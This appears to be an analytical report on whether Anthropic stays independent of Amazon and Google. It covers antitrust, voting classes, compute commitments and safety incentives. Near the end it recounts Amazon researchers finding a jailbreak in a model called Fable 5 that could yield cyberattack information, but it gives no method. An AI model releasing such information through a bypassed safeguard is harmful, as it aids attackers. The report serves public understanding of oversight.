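The department still asked for advance notice of new AI investments in its post-trial brief of May 2025 (Department of Justice (2025)). But the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, contains no order to sell AI investments, no ban on new ones and no requirement to give advance notice of them.

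Anthropic could benefit from the court's judgment against Google, one of its largest shareholders. The judgment restricts Google's distribution deals involving AI. For example, Google may not pay phone makers on condition that they keep rival AI products off their devices. The judgment defines a rival product as one that Google does not own, which should include Claude despite Google's minority stake in Anthropic. An AI developer with a plan to compete in search can also apply for some of Google's search data.

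### Since the April 2026 deals

No competition authority appears to have opened a new review of either partnership since April 2026, and the FTC's 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI concerns consumer protection. Yet the deals are now far larger than those the authorities examined. Anthropic had promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon when the FTC did its study, and has now promised more than $100 billion. If the US court had adopted the Justice Department's last proposal, Google would probably have had to notify the department before investing in April.

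The British size test would also be easier to meet today. Since January 1, 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has provided a third way to meet it, designed for deals in which a large company buys into a smaller one. It applies if one company has at least a 33 percent share of supply and more than £350 million of turnover in the UK, and the other has a sufficient connection to the country. The two companies don't need to sell the same thing. The act also tightened the two existing routes. It raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million, and the 25 percent test now requires at least one of the companies to have UK turnover above £10 million.

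Google could meet the 33 percent requirement through search alone, and Amazon might do so in cloud computing or online retail. Anthropic may well pass the ordinary turnover test too. At April's run-rate of more than $30 billion, it would need less than half a percent of its sales to come from Britain. However, the CMA uses sales from the last full financial year, which were much lower.

The CMA would still have to find material influence. For Google, it would have to show that the newer contracts had changed the position it found in 2024. For Amazon, it would have to decide whether there was material influence at all, which it had left open.

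The CMA's deadline for acting on the April investments, four months after their completion, passed in August, unless the contract terms that Anthropic published in October count as material facts the CMA did not already have. If the CMA treated Google's purchase of about $10 billion in shares on November 20 as a new merger situation, it would have until about March 20, 2027, to act.

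## Do the contracts leave Anthropic independent?

The contracts give Amazon and Google almost no formal control over Anthropic, but they commit it to buying computing from both companies well into the 2030s. Leaving its investors could be ruinous for a developer even if they have no votes. Whether Anthropic is free from outside control, free commercially, and free to put safety before revenue are therefore separate questions.

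### Who can vote

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
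| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Amazon and Google together own about 28 percent of Anthropic but can't elect anyone to its board. Delaware law generally lets a class of shareholders vote on a change that would worsen its own rights. This narrow exception helps Amazon and Google protect their investment but doesn't let them steer the company. If Amazon sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A shares, but the founders keep 50.1 percent of the vote no matter how many Class A shares exist.

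Criticism of this structure concerns the founders more than the investors. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. Anthropic's recent announcement that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had been appointed as a trustee fits that description.

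Defenders of Anthropic's independence can fairly say that Amazon and Google have no part in overruling the Trust. That answers the charge of investor control, but it doesn't make the Trust secure, because founders and employees also own ordinary shares and may want growth for the same reasons Amazon does.

### Ownership caps and consultation rights

According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's notes can convert into shares only while it owns no more than 12 percent of Anthropic. Amazon already owns 14.6 percent, so the cap can't be a simple limit on its total stake. The contract probably calculates the percentage differently from the prospectus.

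Lichtenberg also reports that Amazon chose not to waive the cap when Anthropic listed. If Amazon can waive it, the cap does little to protect Anthropic. An investor may itself want such a limit, for instance to avoid accounting rules that apply to larger holdings. Converting every note would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6 percent, still without a vote. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, against a listing price of $83, so Amazon has a strong financial reason to convert eventually.

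For Google, the last published cap is the 15 percent in the court papers that Siegler discussed in 2025. Some limit still applies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) found that Anthropic could sell Google fewer shares in November if the full purchase would take Google past a contractual threshold, with a note covering the rest of the money. The article doesn't give the threshold. Google ended up with 13.4 percent, which is consistent with a 15 percent cap but doesn't confirm it.

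It is also unclear whether the consultation rights that the Competition and Markets Authority found in 2024 still apply. Companies often end investors' special rights when they go public, though a commercial partner may keep rights in a separate agreement. In any case, Amazon's right to counter another buyer's offer would matter less now, because nobody can buy Anthropic against the founders' wishes.

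### What Anthropic must buy

Anthropic has much less freedom as a customer. Sean took the following minimum purchase commitments from the amended S-1 of November 2 and spread each evenly over its term.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall; it can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct |
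| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or drop capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |

The three minimums total $276.2 billion, of which Google and Amazon account for about 84 percent. Their minimums make up about 26 percent of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure in all.

That second figure understates Anthropic's reliance on Google. It excludes the further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which would raise the two companies' share to more than a third. Some of the remaining commitments are to Broadcom, Google's partner in the TPU agreement, so part of that money probably pays for Google-designed chips.

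Anthropic can still add suppliers, and has done so, but leaving one would be expensive. If it moved all its work from Amazon to Google next year, it would still owe Amazon the full minimum until 2036 and would have to rewrite its Trainium software.

Amazon's maximum investment of $33 billion is 30 percent of what Anthropic must spend with Amazon, and Google's, at about $43 billion, is about 35 percent of what Anthropic must spend with Google. Amazon's $33 billion would cover three years of the ten-year minimum at the average annual rate of spending.

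These ratios don't measure a discount, a profit or a degree of control. Amazon received shares and notes for its investment, and Anthropic doesn't have to repay the notes in cash if they convert to shares. Anthropic is buying computing that it would otherwise have to find elsewhere, and Amazon must spend much of that revenue on building and powering data centers. The investment and the spending also cover different periods, since Amazon began investing in 2023 and Anthropic's spending runs to 2036.

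### Selling through the investors

Anthropic also sells to many of its customers through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bill businesses for Claude and pass the money on, less a fee. According to EconoTimes, these marketplaces accounted for 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025.

The share has since fallen. It was 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and 44 percent over the first nine months. Those figures imply about 40 percent in the third quarter, so Anthropic's direct sales are growing faster than its sales through the marketplaces. The marketplaces remain expensive. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg finding that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

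In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the arrangement gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", which they could use to compete with Claude. It also warns that they may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Companies list even unlikely dangers in the risk factors of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't prove that any of this has happened. But they contradict the impression left by Anthropic's announcements, which presented the same relationships almost entirely as a benefit.

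No reported term lets Amazon or Google decide whom Anthropic may serve. Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 also showed that it will quarrel with a very large customer. It would have more to lose by refusing business that mattered to Amazon, because Amazon both supplies its computing and sells its models, and could respond in either role.

### Two suppliers, or three kinds of chip?

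PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, argues that Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google because they are both its largest investors and its "largest revenue counterparties". It says a retreat by either would hurt both Anthropic's sales and its shareholder base. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry, told Axios in November that the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, as Lichtenberg reports.

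Anthropic's defense is that it has diversified. When it announced its May 2026 funding round, Anthropic (2026) described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest cloud platforms, and listed new capacity from SpaceX alongside the deals with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom. Because its models run on three kinds of chip, no single company can shut Anthropic down, and Amazon and Google each have reason to fear losing work to the other.

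The cloud companies also depend on Anthropic. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals about 19 percent of the services that AWS customers had contracted for but not yet received at the end of September. Amazon would damage its own forecasts if it treated Anthropic badly enough to give Anthropic grounds to cancel.

This defense works well against the fear that one supplier could dictate terms, but less well against a shortage. Nearly every company that can supply a gigawatt of computing, including SpaceX, also competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic can't quickly move its work elsewhere if none of them has spare capacity. Amazon also has to serve OpenAI, another large AI developer. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* notes that Amazon had invested $50 billion in OpenAI two months before its April deal with Anthropic.

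Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) says the low share price in that April deal suggests Amazon negotiated better terms than other investors. But a late entry into the February round explains the price at least as well.

### The circular-financing argument

Critics of circular financing argue that suppliers inflate demand by giving customers the money to buy from them. The FTC's staff raised a version of this argument in 2025. Broadcom is a newer and more direct example. Rijo found that it will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash.

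Anthropic's customers are the best answer to this argument. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investor quoted in Anthropic's May announcement, credits Claude's progress with "large-scale adoption" by demanding organizations. Gerstner has money at stake, but the accounts support his point. Anthropic's revenue was almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly as much as Amazon had invested since 2023.

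Mowshowitz notes that by October, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still held about $131 billion. It had therefore used a net of only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding, and customers had paid for most of the computing. This is compatible with PitchBook's observation that Anthropic had not yet generated any cumulative free cash flow, since the company had still spent slightly more than it had brought in.

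Anthropic describes its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft as customers too, so some of its revenue may come from them rather than from outside. The money from sales through the cloud marketplaces, however, comes from other businesses.

So the strong version of the argument, that the cloud companies' cash comes straight back to them as sales, has been wrong so far. The future is less certain. According to EconoTimes, Mitchell Green of the investment firm Lead Edge Capital said before the listing that Anthropic must grow substantially to meet its computing commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) shows how quickly the balance can change, since the loss followed an operating profit of $974 million one quarter earlier. If growth stalled, Anthropic might need new money from the same companies it owed for computing, in which case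 their cash would come back to them as sales.

### Safety against revenue

No reported term gives Amazon or Google a say in whether Anthropic trains, releases or withdraws a model. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts, but the securities rules it cited let a company withhold only information that is not material to investors. It would be very hard to argue that a supplier's veto over releases is immaterial.

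Financial pressure could influence safety decisions even without such a clause. Google's revenue targets reward Anthropic for selling more, and delaying a model could cause it to miss one. Amazon's capacity targets are less closely tied to release dates. Because the thresholds are redacted, outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to meeting them.

The revenue targets probably put little pressure on Anthropic today. About $10 billion of Google's conditional sum remains, which is roughly 8 percent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held on September 30. It would be foolish to release a dangerous model for that amount. The targets may have mattered more in April, when $30 billion depended on them and Anthropic had less money.

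The purchase commitments are a heavier burden, because Anthropic owes the money even if it decides to sell less. By Sean's figures, $69.8 billion of its commitments to all suppliers falls due in the 12 months after September 30, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Even if it sold nothing, its $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover bills at that rate for almost two years, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Delaying a new model also wouldn't stop sales of existing ones. Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of several months, but it could not afford to withdraw its main products for years. Each new commitment shortens the time it could go without revenue from them.

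Mowshowitz thinks that in its S-1 Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow development unless the whole industry did. It paused unilaterally a month later, so he was too pessimistic about whether it would act alone at all, though it may resume before it has sacrificed much.

He also reads the S-1 as an admission that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic would face that pressure even if Amazon and Google had never invested, but the contracts add to it by making it more expensive to lose customers.

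### When Amazon went to the government

The clearest public case of an investor acting against Anthropic's immediate interests came in June 2026, when Amazon asked for more caution. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 as a safer version of its Mythos model, which it considered too skilled at hacking for the general public. Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that could give users information for a cyberattack.

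According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or remove its models, and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took its most powerful models off the market and restored them on July 1.

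This account comes partly from two people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to make Jassy's part look incidental. Other evidence also counts against the idea of a plot. Reuters reported in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Jassy was "among" the technology leaders who had raised concerns that week. Nolan's sources also say Jassy told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. Amazon resells Claude and is a large shareholder in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a ban. Nobody has produced evidence that Jassy asked for export controls.

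Still, the episode shows a kind of influence that voting rules and ownership caps don't limit. Amazon had the staff to test Anthropic's newest model within days, and a chief executive the Treasury secretary would listen to immediately. As an unintended result, Anthropic lost control of its release schedule for nearly three weeks.

There is no public evidence that Amazon or Google has pressed Anthropic to release a model early, weaken a test or lower a safeguard. This is only modest evidence that neither has done so, because such pressure would be hard to see. An executive could apply it in a phone call, and neither side would have to disclose it. Anthropic's managers could also anticipate what a supplier wanted without being asked. Britain's CMA read internal documents in 2024, but it was looking for influence over commercial policy, and the largest contracts did not yet exist. The outside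 evaluators now working inside Anthropic might notice an unexplained change to a test or a release decision, but they may not see the computing negotiations behind it.
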